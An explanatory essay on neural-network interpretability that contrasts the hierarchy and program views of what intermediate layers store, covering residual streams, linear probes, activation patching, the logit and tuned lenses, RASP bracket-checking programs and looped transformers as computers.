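# Depth as sequential computation in neural networks, and what intermediate layers store

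## Layers, depth and how activations are read

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new one, which the next layer takes as input. The people who build a network choose how many layers it has and how to train it, but not what the middle layers compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, makes the more general point that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

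*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), a standard textbook, describes two views of what a network's layers do. On the hierarchy view, each layer represents the input by more abstract features built from those below. On the program view, layers are successive instructions, and the numbers they produce are the program's memory. Later work added the refinement view, on which many layers repeatedly improve the same estimate of the answer, and the compression view, on which layers progressively discard information about the input that the task does not need. Different parts of a single network could fit different views, but the views predict different contents for a middle layer, and researchers have ways to examine those contents.

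### A network of two layers

Take a network that receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should output the distance between them. Its first layer computes two sums, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its second layer adds the two results:

$$h = (\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2),\ \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

For the inputs 3 and 5, the sums are −2 and 2, so the first layer produces (0, 2) and the second layer produces 2. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Running an input through all the layers to get an output is called a forward pass. A forward pass on 5 and 3 produces the activations (2, 0) in the first layer and, again, the output 2.

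Computing a distance requires both layers, since no single layer of this kind can do it. It also requires the step that replaces negatives with zero, because without that step the two sums would cancel and the output would be zero for every input.

In this example, anyone can work out what the middle layer stores. Its two activations give the size of the gap between the inputs, and whichever activation is above zero shows which input was larger. They don't give the inputs themselves, because 103 and 105 also produce (0, 2). In a real network, training sets the weights (the multipliers in the sums), a layer has thousands of activations, and nobody has a readable formula to consult.

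### Transformers and the residual stream

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. Each position starts with a vector (a list of numbers) that represents its token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Each layer then updates every position's vector in two steps.

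The first step, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. If the proportions for the sixth position are 0.9 on the second and 0.1 on the fifth, its update is 0.9 times a vector computed from the second position plus 0.1 times one computed from the fifth. The proportions depend on how well a "query" vector at the receiving position matches a "key" vector at each source. A layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own weights, and adds up their results.

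The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), applies the same function at every position, using only the vector at that position. Like the distance network above, it computes weighted sums, applies a simple nonlinear function, then computes weighted sums again. It is much larger, typically with four times as many intermediate numbers as the vector has entries.

Neither step replaces the vector; each adds to it. Let $h_l$ be the vectors that enter layer $l$, $a_l$ the output of its attention step and $m_l$ the output of its MLP. The update, in the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, is

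$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Attention computes $a_l$ from $h_l$, and the MLP computes $m_l$ from $h_l + a_l$, in both cases after a step that rescales the numbers. The running vector $h$ at each position is the residual stream. Repeating the update from the first layer to the last shows what the stream contains at the end:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added. A final output step multiplies this sum by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

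Layers communicate only through this sum, the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory. They saw hints that some attention heads and MLP units cancel earlier information by adding its negative.

The best-known example from Elhage and colleagues involves two layers that interact through the residual stream. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model should predict C. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. In a later layer, a second head's query at the final B matches that information, and the head copies C forward and raises its score. The second head depends on what the first one added, so the two cannot work in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues found heads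 of this second type, called induction heads, only in models with at least two attention layers.

### Probes, and the difference between present and used

Researchers use four tools to find out what a layer's activations contain and what they do. The oldest is the probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a layer's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Alain and Bengio in 2017 as an early and influential example. They trained simple classifiers on one layer after another to see how well the answer could be predicted from each layer's activations.

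To train a probe, an experimenter runs the network on many inputs with known labels (say, sentences marked true or false), saves the activations of one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from them. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute only a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h + b$. If the probe does well on inputs that weren't used in training, the layer's activations contain information about the label.

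Whether the network uses it is another matter, and the distance network shows why. A linear probe can tell which input was larger: it computes $h_1 - h_2$, and the sign gives the answer every time. But the output doesn't depend on that sign at all. (0, 2) and (2, 0) both lead to 2. One can even erase the information, by subtracting from the activations their component along the probe's direction $w$:

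$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Removing the component along $w = (1, -1)$ changes the activations from (0, 2) to (1, 1). They no longer show which input was larger, but the output is still 2, so the network didn't use the order of the inputs, even though it was present in the middle layer. This erasure test, known as amnesic probing, is less conclusive in large networks. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output doesn't establish that the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same result in another way.

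Something similar happens in real language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing truthfulness probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

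The gap narrowed to about 12% against 8.5% when the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. So the features that only the probe favored do have some effect on the model. This result comes from a single task on a single model, but other work has found a similar pattern. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered relations between a concept and its parent category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carried these relations had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

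Probes can also mislead about what information the activations contain. A powerful probe may compute the answer from other information in the activations, even if the network hasn't computed it. The usual check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, its success is weak evidence about the network. A weak probe, on the other hand, can miss information that is encoded in a complex way. Some researchers therefore use the term "usable information" for what a decoder of limited power can extract.

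### Skipping layers and patching activations

An experimenter has to intervene on a network to learn what it uses. The crudest way is layer skipping, which removes one layer's contribution during a forward pass. The residual stream makes this easy, because setting $h_{s+1} = h_s$ skips layer $s$ while the later layers still run.

Csordás and colleagues measure two things after a skip. One is the change in the model's output probabilities. The other is the change in what each later layer $l$ contributes, as a share of its normal contribution:

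$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

The bars mark values from the run in which layer $s$ is skipped. A large value means that layer $l$ depended, directly or through other layers, on what layer $s$ had added. A variant of the experiment skips a layer only at early positions and measures the effect only at later ones, which identifies results that the model uses again later in the text.

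Skipping a layer shows that it matters for some output, but not what it contributed, and the measured effect can overstate or understate its importance. The effect may be too large because later layers receive a vector unlike those in training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. It may be too small because other components can compensate for the loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which such backup components restored about 70% of what the experimenters had removed. A component can therefore look dispensable in this test even if the model uses it in an ordinary run.

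Activation patching is a more selective method that copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with an example of factual recall. An experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the copied activations carried information about the landmark, and the model used it. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information is.

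The choice of the two inputs determines what the experiment can detect. In the distance network, replacing the middle activations from a run on 3 and 5 with those from a run on 3 and 10 changes the output from 2 to 7. Replacing them with those from a run on 5 and 3 leaves the output at 2, because the two runs differ only in the order of the inputs. Similarly, the Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch won't find the parts of the model that register that the sentence is in English or that it calls for a place name.

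The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary to keep it. Suppose that a result requires both components A and B. If both are wrong, restoring A alone doesn't restore the result, but corrupting A alone in a correct run breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but corrupting A has no visible effect because B still produces the result. An experimenter who tries only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions more generally that a successful patch doesn't prove a unique cause and a failed one doesn't prove irrelevance.

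Activations at layer 20 include the effects of the 19 layers before it. If patching the residual stream there restores the right answer, the necessary information was present by layer 20, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

Patching can also reveal differences that probe accuracy alone does not. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines maze-solving networks that carry two internal states. Probes found information about the whole path in both states, but patching one state transferred the intermediate path from one run to another more strongly than patching the other.

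### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the network's final output step to an intermediate layer, to see which answer it already favors. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores, the lens is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

Reading the stream this way amounts to skipping all the remaining layers, because the stream is a running sum. It gives a ranked list of tokens for every layer. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model has to continue A B C A B, and the lens shows C in the top 20 at layer 6 and first at the end.

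The logit lens needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2, where a blogger first tried it in 2020, but it breaks down on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M, a very small language model, is within 0.007 bits of the much larger Pythia 12B.

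They trace the failures to two causes. A middle layer may encode the same information along different directions from the last one, so the output matrix misreads it. The later layers may also add a roughly constant amount to the stream whatever the input, and the lens leaves that out. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the activations through a correction trained separately for each layer:

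$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction, which makes the readings much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also removed from the model the directions the tuned lens relied on most. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's own output, which is some evidence that the model uses the information the lens reads.

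However, a lens trained to reproduce the final answer may miss the steps that lead to it, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the plain one does. To answer "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is?", for example, the model may have to compute "Texas" in a middle layer. If a lens shows "Austin" at layer 30, we still can't tell whether the model ever represented "Texas".

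## The view that layers build a hierarchy of features

Goodfellow and colleagues motivate the hierarchy view with the problem of finding cars in photographs. A program could look for wheels, but a wheel is hard to describe in terms of pixels because shadows can fall across it, the sun can glare off the metal, and a fender can hide part of it.

A deep network splits image recognition into easier steps. The first layer finds edges by comparing the brightness of neighboring pixels. The second finds corners and contours, which are collections of edges. The third finds parts of objects, which are collections of corners and contours. The network can then identify a car, a person or an animal from these parts.

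The textbook's pictures of these steps come from a real network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 classes. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every place in the image, so it can detect a feature anywhere. To see what a feature in a middle layer responds to, they kept one of its activations, set the rest of the layer to zero, and ran the layers approximately in reverse, back to pixels. The result shows which parts of the photograph produced the activation.

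They did this for a random selection of features, using the nine strongest activations of each. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colors, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had features for dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses, though one of its features responded to the grass behind the objects.

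These labels are human interpretations of the strongest activations, and weaker activations might fit them less well. Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test that doesn't rely on interpreting images by eye. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in photographs of five different dogs. This changed the layer 5 activations more consistently than covering random parts did, so layer 5 seems to represent eyes and noses as such. By layer 7 the difference had almost vanished, perhaps because the last layers were distinguishing between breeds.

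### Factors of variation and the reuse of features

The example assumes that several separate sources of influence, which Goodfellow and colleagues call factors of variation, shape each input. For a photograph of a car, they include the car's position and color and the angle and brightness of the sun. Many factors affect every pixel at once, so the pixels of a red car may be almost black at night. A good representation disentangles the factors, so that a later layer can extract the car's color without accounting for the lighting. It may also drop factors that the task doesn't need, although Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, preferred to discard as little as practical.

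Having many layers helps because different complex features can be built from the same simple ones. A network that detects edges once can use those edges to detect wheels, windows and faces. Bengio and colleagues point out that the number of paths through a network, and so the number of ways to reuse its parts, can grow exponentially with depth.

The Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial source of data, makes it easy to count how many fewer units a network needs if it builds features level by level. The model replaces a label with a short row of symbols, then replaces each of those with another row, and so on for a fixed number of levels. The network is given only the last row and has to recover the label. Suppose each level has four symbols, each symbol has two possible replacements, and every replacement is a pair. After five levels the row has 32 symbols. Producing it takes 1 + 2 + 4 +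 8 + 16 = 31 choices between two replacements, so a single label can lead to $2^{31}$ rows, or about two billion. But there are only 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 replacement rules. A network that stored every row separately would need billions of units, while one that works upward level by level needs about 40 detectors, which it can reuse at every position.

Training won't necessarily find such a network, even though one exists. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), depth helps with learning only if each step exposes a new signal that is statistically detectable from the step before. The Random Hierarchy Model meets this condition. Pairs of symbols that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the label, so the first layer can learn to group them before the later layers have learned anything. The next layer can then do the same with the groups.

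*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a convolutional network with one layer per level needs roughly $m^L$ training examples, where $L$ is the number of levels and $m$ is the number of replacements per symbol. An earlier conjecture, still unproven, is that a shallow network needs about $m^{s^L}$, where $s$ is the number of symbols in a replacement. In the example above, the deep network would need 32 examples and the shallow one four billion, ignoring constants. The proof relies on training the layers one at a time and on a network whose connections already match the tree.

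Photographs and text don't come with a known hierarchy, but Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, argues that people supply one through the labels they give things. Some labels are simple ("curved line") and others are built from simpler ones ("leaf"). Daniely proves that residual networks, in which each layer adds to a running sum as in a transformer, can learn very deep hierarchies of this kind. The proof assumes that every training example has all of its labels, though Daniely notes that in practice an example usually has just one.

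### Probes at every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016) tested how the answer becomes easier to read with depth in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, the early probing work mentioned in the previous section. They fitted a linear probe after each of the 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, a residual network already trained on ImageNet, to predict the class of the photograph. The blocks form four stages, and the image's resolution falls from one stage to the next.

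| Stage | Blocks | Probe error after the first block | Probe error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 8–13 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 14–16 | 41% | 31% |

The error was 99% on the raw pixels. It fell at almost every block and rose only once, by one percentage point. The error also fell gradually in Inception v3, another image network. Training directly pushed only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in earlier layers was a by-product.

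The layers made information about the class more usable, but they added none, because everything a layer receives comes from the photograph. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

The result fits the hierarchy view, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes predicted only the final class, so they don't show whether the middle layers represented wheels or other intermediate features. A network that improved a single guess from layer to layer would produce much the same table. Some of the improvement may not require learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights.

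Zeiler and Fergus had already found a similar trend on Caltech-256, another collection of photographs, which their network had not been trained on. A linear classifier got 25% of the photographs right using features from layer 1 and 72% using features from layer 7. The network's features were therefore at least useful beyond its training task, as one would expect if they describe what is in the image.

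### When many layers beat one

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, looked for the conditions under which depth helps a transformer. Their models receive a set of examples, each a vector $x$ paired with a number $y$, and have to predict $y$ for a new $x$. A hidden vector $\theta$ connects the two:

$$y = \theta \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

Each set of examples has its own $\theta$, which the model must infer during the forward pass. A layer can extract only a few numbers from the examples, and each number amounts to a noisy measurement of $\theta$ along one direction. Raj and Reddy keep the total number of measurements fixed, so an eight-layer model might take one measurement per layer, while a one-layer model takes all eight at once. The deep model has an advantage because each measurement can depend on the results of earlier ones.

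Whether this is worth anything depends on the prior, the distribution from which $\theta$ comes. Suppose that the prior is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with covariance $C_0$, that the rows of a matrix $A$ are the directions measured, and that the noise has variance $\tau^2$. The uncertainty that remains is then

$$C = C_0 - C_0 A^\top \left[ A (C_0 + \tau^2 I) A^\top \right]^{-1} A\, C_0$$

This formula doesn't include the measurement results. The best directions are therefore the same whatever the results are, so one layer does as well as eight.

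Now suppose that $\theta$ comes from a tree with eight levels of forks. Each of the 255 forks has its own entry in $\theta$. A route runs from the root to one of the 256 ends. The entry for each fork on the route is positive or negative, depending on which way the route turns there, and all other entries are zero. A deep model can measure the entry for the root, learn from its sign which fork comes next, measure that one, and so on. Without noise, eight measurements reveal the whole route.

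A one-layer model's measurements must be fixed before any of the route is known. If it measures individual forks from the top down, eight measurements fully cover only three levels. It can do better by measuring a sum over all the forks at one level, which gives the turn at that level directly. But this weakens the signal relative to the noise, because most of the forks in the sum contribute nothing. In the setting that Raj and Reddy analyze, noise limits such sums to about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for the step-by-step method.

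Trained models behaved largely as predicted. With the Gaussian prior, deep and one-layer models had about the same error. With the tree prior, the deep model did better than the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute, but it did worse than the step-by-step method, even with larger MLPs.

They then used patching to check how the deep model did it. In their design, a layer's keys determine what it measures. They recorded the keys from a run on one route and inserted them into a run on another route, starting at a chosen layer. The error was large only when the two routes parted near the root and the patch began in an early layer. So the deep model chooses its later measurements to suit the route, and using measurements chosen for a different route can increase its error.

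This is good evidence that depth helps when the hidden structure of the data is a tree, at least on a small artificial task. Most of the experiments used a simplified transformer, but the advantage also appeared in conventional ones. Here the hierarchy starts with the broadest distinction and moves to finer ones in later layers, whereas an image network starts with small details and ends with the whole object. The contents of the middle layers describe the examples and also determine what the next layer reads. Raj and Reddy call them a "state variable", which is closer to the language of the program view.

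### One transformer layer per level of grammar

Sentences have a hierarchy too, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer can follow this hierarchy level by level. Their result covers grammars in which every sentence has the same number of levels, $d$, and no phrase can contain itself.

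In the sentence "the old dog slept", an attention head in the first transformer layer gathers the words "the old dog". The MLP looks up this combination in its stored rules and writes the symbol for a noun phrase into an unused part of the residual stream. The next layer combines phrases in the same way. After $d$ such layers, a stack of $5d + 7$ feedforward layers (MLPs without attention) computes which symbols could come next at each level, from the top down, ending with the words that may follow. Treating the same grammar as one long chain of states would require exponentially many states in $d$.

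Symbols stay in the residual stream in this construction, so a middle layer contains both the phrases found so far and the words that make them up. For transformers, the hierarchy view is therefore best read as a claim about the most abstract features present at a given depth, since simpler features may remain alongside them.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Nandakumar and colleagues chose the weights by hand and used a simplified attention that depends only on position. The required size also grows with the number of different tree shapes, so the result is a poor guide to real text. For trained models, they cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), who trained 12-layer transformers on artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens. The models generated correct sentences almost every time, and linear probes could read the grammar's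 hidden symbols from the activations of the final layers. This doesn't show that each level of the grammar had its own layer.

### Does one layer match one level?

The hierarchy view implies that a middle layer's activations describe the input at a level of abstraction that matches the layer's depth. This is hard to believe of a network with hundreds of layers, since there are surely not hundreds of levels of abstraction between pixels and the concept of a dog. Such a network also doesn't have to use every layer. When Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half, their probes showed that the first half remained unused.

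*Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) gathered experimental evidence against matching layers to levels. If each layer built a new level from the one below, removing a layer would leave the next one with input it couldn't use. This happens in VGG, an older design without a running sum: in a 15-layer version trained to sort images into ten classes, removing any layer raised the error to about 90%, no better than guessing. But removing a layer from a trained residual network usually did little harm, and in a 110-layer residual network, reordering some layers also had little effect.

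Greff and colleagues reply that matching each layer to one level of the hierarchy was an implicit assumption. They argue that a level may span a whole stage of layers, which together improve a single set of features, so they don't reject the hierarchy itself. Goodfellow and colleagues had already allowed for more layers than levels. In their example, a face has one eye in shadow, and a system that sees only the other eye can detect the face and then infer that a second eye is probably there. The example has two levels of concepts, eyes and faces, but going back and forth between them $n$ times takes $2n$ layers of computation.

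The reply is reasonable, but the ResNet-50 probes don't particularly support it. If the level of abstraction changed between stages, one might expect the class to become easier to read there. Error fell by 63 points from the first block to the last, but only 10 of those points came at the three boundaries between stages, and the fall per block was slightly smaller there than within stages. These results don't refute the reply either, because better versions of the same features could also make the class easier to read.

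Allowing levels to span several layers also makes the view harder to test, because it no longer predicts which layer will contain a given feature. It still predicts that simple features appear before the complex ones built from them, and that what a middle layer stores is about the input.

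## The view that layers run a program and hold its memory

In one paragraph of their first chapter, Goodfellow and colleagues compare a layer's activations to the state of a computer's memory after the computer has executed a set of instructions in parallel. In the distance network, the first layer executes two instructions at once, one for each difference, and the memory then holds the activations (0, 2).

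A deeper network can execute more instructions in sequence, and later instructions can use the results of earlier ones. A wider layer doesn't offer this, because instructions within a layer can't depend on each other's results. A later chapter of the textbook gives an example of such a sequence, in which a program locates the objects in a picture, then separates them, then recognizes each one.

Another claim in the paragraph is that some activations may help the program run, as counters and pointers do in ordinary software, rather than describe the input. A counter might record how many times a step has run, and a pointer records where to find something in memory. The hierarchy view does not account for such numbers, since it treats everything in a layer as a feature of the input.

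The textbook's evidence for depth fits both views. In an experiment on reading house numbers from photographs, three-layer networks began to overfit at around 20 million weights, while deeper ones could benefit from more than 60 million. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this could be because the deeper networks build features from simpler features, or because they run a program whose steps depend on each other.

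### Three kinds of stored information

Someone adding up a receipt by hand has the printed prices, a running total and a finger on the current line. The prices describe the input. The total is a partial result, a value computed from the input because a later step needs it. The finger's position is state information, which organizes the work. If the prices change, the total changes, but the finger still moves down one line at a time.

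The running total is also a fact about the receipt, but it is a partial result because the person uses it to continue the calculation. A probe that reads such a value from a layer can't show by itself that the network uses it. State information can also be hard to identify because it can depend on the input, as the finger's movements do if the person skips items marked as returned.

### Checking brackets in two layers

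A string of brackets is balanced if each closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening bracket and no opening bracket is left unpaired. The string "())(" has two of each but isn't balanced. A program can check for balance in three steps. It first computes the running balance, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For "())(" this is 1, 0, −1, 0. It then flags any negative value, here the one at the third position. Finally, it combines the flag with the final balance. The string is balanced only if the final balance is zero and there is no flag, so "())(" fails because of its flag, even though its final balance is zero. The program needs the final balance too, because "(()" has no flag but ends at 1.

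In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) wrote this program in RASP, a programming language they designed to match what a transformer can do. One RASP operation selects which positions each position reads from, and another averages the values there. Together they correspond to an attention head. The remaining operations do the same calculation at every position, as an MLP does.

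Because attention averages, the program can't count brackets directly. It computes the share of opening brackets so far, $o_i$, and the share of closing ones, $c_i$, then multiplies the difference by the position number $i$ to get the balance:

$$b_i = i\,(o_i - c_i)$$

At the third position of "())(", this is 3 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1. The full computation takes two layers:

| Step | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
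| Layer 1, attention: share of opening brackets | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Layer 1, attention: share of closing brackets | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Layer 1, MLP: running balance | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, MLP: is it negative? | no | no | yes | no |
| Layer 2, attention: share of negative balances so far | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Layer 2, MLP: verdict so far | incomplete | balanced | impossible | impossible |

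The brackets describe the input, while the balance and flags are partial results. The position number is the same for every string, so it is closer to state information.

Layer 1 has to come first because layer 2 averages the flags that layer 1 writes. The last position also needs its own balance and the third position's flag, both of which come from layer 1. Without the flag, it couldn't distinguish "())(" from "()()", since both end with a balance of zero.

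The same rule gives the number of layers for any RASP program. Each attention step must come in a later layer than the attention steps whose results it uses, while steps that don't depend on each other can share a layer. The number of layers therefore depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, so a program with many lines can still fit in a few layers.

A layer may also store a partial result in an unexpected form. Finding negative balances requires only the sign of $o_i - c_i$, so a network could skip the multiplication and store (1, 0, −1/3, 0). Weiss and colleagues use this shortcut in another program. A linear probe trained to predict the whole-number balance might do poorly on such a layer, even though the layer contains everything the next step needs.

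With several kinds of brackets, the program also needs something like a pointer, because it has to find each closing bracket's partner to accept "([])" and reject "([)]". It gives each bracket a nesting depth and numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. In both strings, the depths are (1, 2, 2, 1) and the numbers are (1, 1, 2, 2). The third bracket is number 2 at depth 2, so its partner is number 1 at depth 2, which is the "[". The two match in the first string but not in the second. The depths and numbers are facts about the string, but the program uses them only as addresses. The program needs four layers, however many kinds of brackets there are.

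### The residual stream as memory

In the bracket program, the balance must still be available when layer 2's MLP runs. A network whose layers replace their input would have to copy the balance forward, but in a transformer it stays in the residual stream by default. This is why Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory. Each attention head reads and writes only a small part of this memory, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can store results without interfering with each other. Elhage and colleagues also found that the starting vectors and the final output step mostly use a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves room for intermediate results.

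Space in the stream is still scarce, so results must share dimensions or be removed to free space for others. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLPs have about 100 times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and all of them write to it. The hints of cancellation mentioned earlier may be a form of "memory management", though Elhage and colleagues caution that the heads and units involved may delete information only in certain cases. If layers clear memory, a partial result may be easy to read in one layer and gone a few layers later, once no remaining step uses it.

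The residual stream has no fixed addresses, unlike a computer's memory. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the weights to match would leave the output unchanged. A value such as the balance therefore doesn't have to be stored in a single entry, and researchers usually have to find the direction that represents it.

### A transformer that works as a general-purpose computer

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer runs each layer once. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) removed this limit by applying the same layers repeatedly. They worked out weights that make this looped model a general-purpose computer.

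The model's input consists of a list of commands, a memory for data and a scratchpad for work in progress. Each position has an address, which is its number in binary with −1 in place of 0. The scratchpad contains a program counter, which is the address of the next command.

To fetch that command, an attention head uses the program counter as its query and the addresses as keys. With 16 positions, an address has four entries, so the matching address scores 4 and every other address scores at most 2. The head amplifies this difference until the other positions get almost no weight, and copies the command into the scratchpad. The MLP then subtracts the scratchpad's old contents. The model fetches data from memory the same way and writes results back similarly.

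The simplest version of the computer has only one type of command. It subtracts the number at address $a$ from the number at address $b$ and stores the result at $b$. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to command $c$, and otherwise it continues with the next command. With unlimited memory, this is enough to write any computer program. The jump is a short calculation on addresses:

$$p_{\text{next}} = 2\max(0,\ p_{+1} - f) + 2\max(0,\ p_c - (1 - f)) - 1$$

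Here $p_{+1}$ is the address of the following command, $p_c$ is the address to jump to, and $f$ is 1 if the result is zero or less and 0 otherwise. The formula applies to each entry of the address. The first term is zero when $f = 1$, leaving $p_c$, and the second term is zero when $f = 0$, leaving $p_{+1}$.

Executing one command takes nine layers. Suppose command 1 subtracts 1 from a stored number and exits if the result is zero, while command 2 always jumps back to command 1. If the stored number starts at 3, the program counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and then to the exit. The model has run its nine layers five times, so the computation is 45 layers deep. A longer program needs more passes but no more layers, although the activations must be slightly wider to hold longer addresses.

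The program counter is the clearest case of state information in these constructions, but it still depends on the input. After the fifth pass, it points to the exit if the stored number started at 3 and to command 2 if it started at 4. A probe could therefore recover information about the input from the program counter, so an activation that contains such information may still organize the processing.

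### Predictions

The program view makes four predictions about a trained network, and the bracket program illustrates each of them.

1. The order of the layers matters. Swapping the two layers of the bracket program makes it useless.
2. Later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. If an experimenter skips layer 1, layer 2 should contribute something quite different from what it normally does.
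3. Experimenters can find partial results and change the answer by altering them. Suppose that an experimenter runs the program on "()()", saves the activations at the third position after layer 1, and patches them into a run on "())(". This removes the only flag, and the program now judges "())(" to be balanced. The same patch after layer 2 has no effect on the final verdict, because the last position has already received the flag.
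4. Some activations don't describe the input. They might record a position, a step number or where to read next.

The hierarchy view shares the first two predictions, at least for layers that build different levels of features. It partly shares the third, because an experimenter can find and alter a wheel detector that a later car detector needs. The fourth is the most distinctive, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks keep counters and pointers. The views also differ on which intermediate values to expect. In a program, a partial result doesn't have to be more abstract than what came before it, and it may be useful only for the next step.

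### What training finds

Like the grammar theorem of Nandakumar and colleagues, these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Giannou and colleagues think models such as GPT-3 could conceivably use similar subroutines, but they stress that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how developers train real models.

Building such networks has since become much easier. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can test interpretability tools on models they fully understand. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to insert exact digital circuits into pretrained language models without further training, which adds about 0.04% to 0.06% to the models' arithmetic. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models designed strategies for a game and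 wrote them directly into the weights of small networks. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and its units worked much like on/off switches. Ordinary code by the same language models still scored higher at the game. Because all these programs were written into the weights rather than learned, they are not evidence about what training produces.

To test their RASP programs, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using as many layers and heads as each task's program needs. The best model for each task reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them and 96% on the other. But the attention patterns clearly matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each symbol occurs, and partly matched on another, reversing a string. They didn't match on either of the two bracket tasks.

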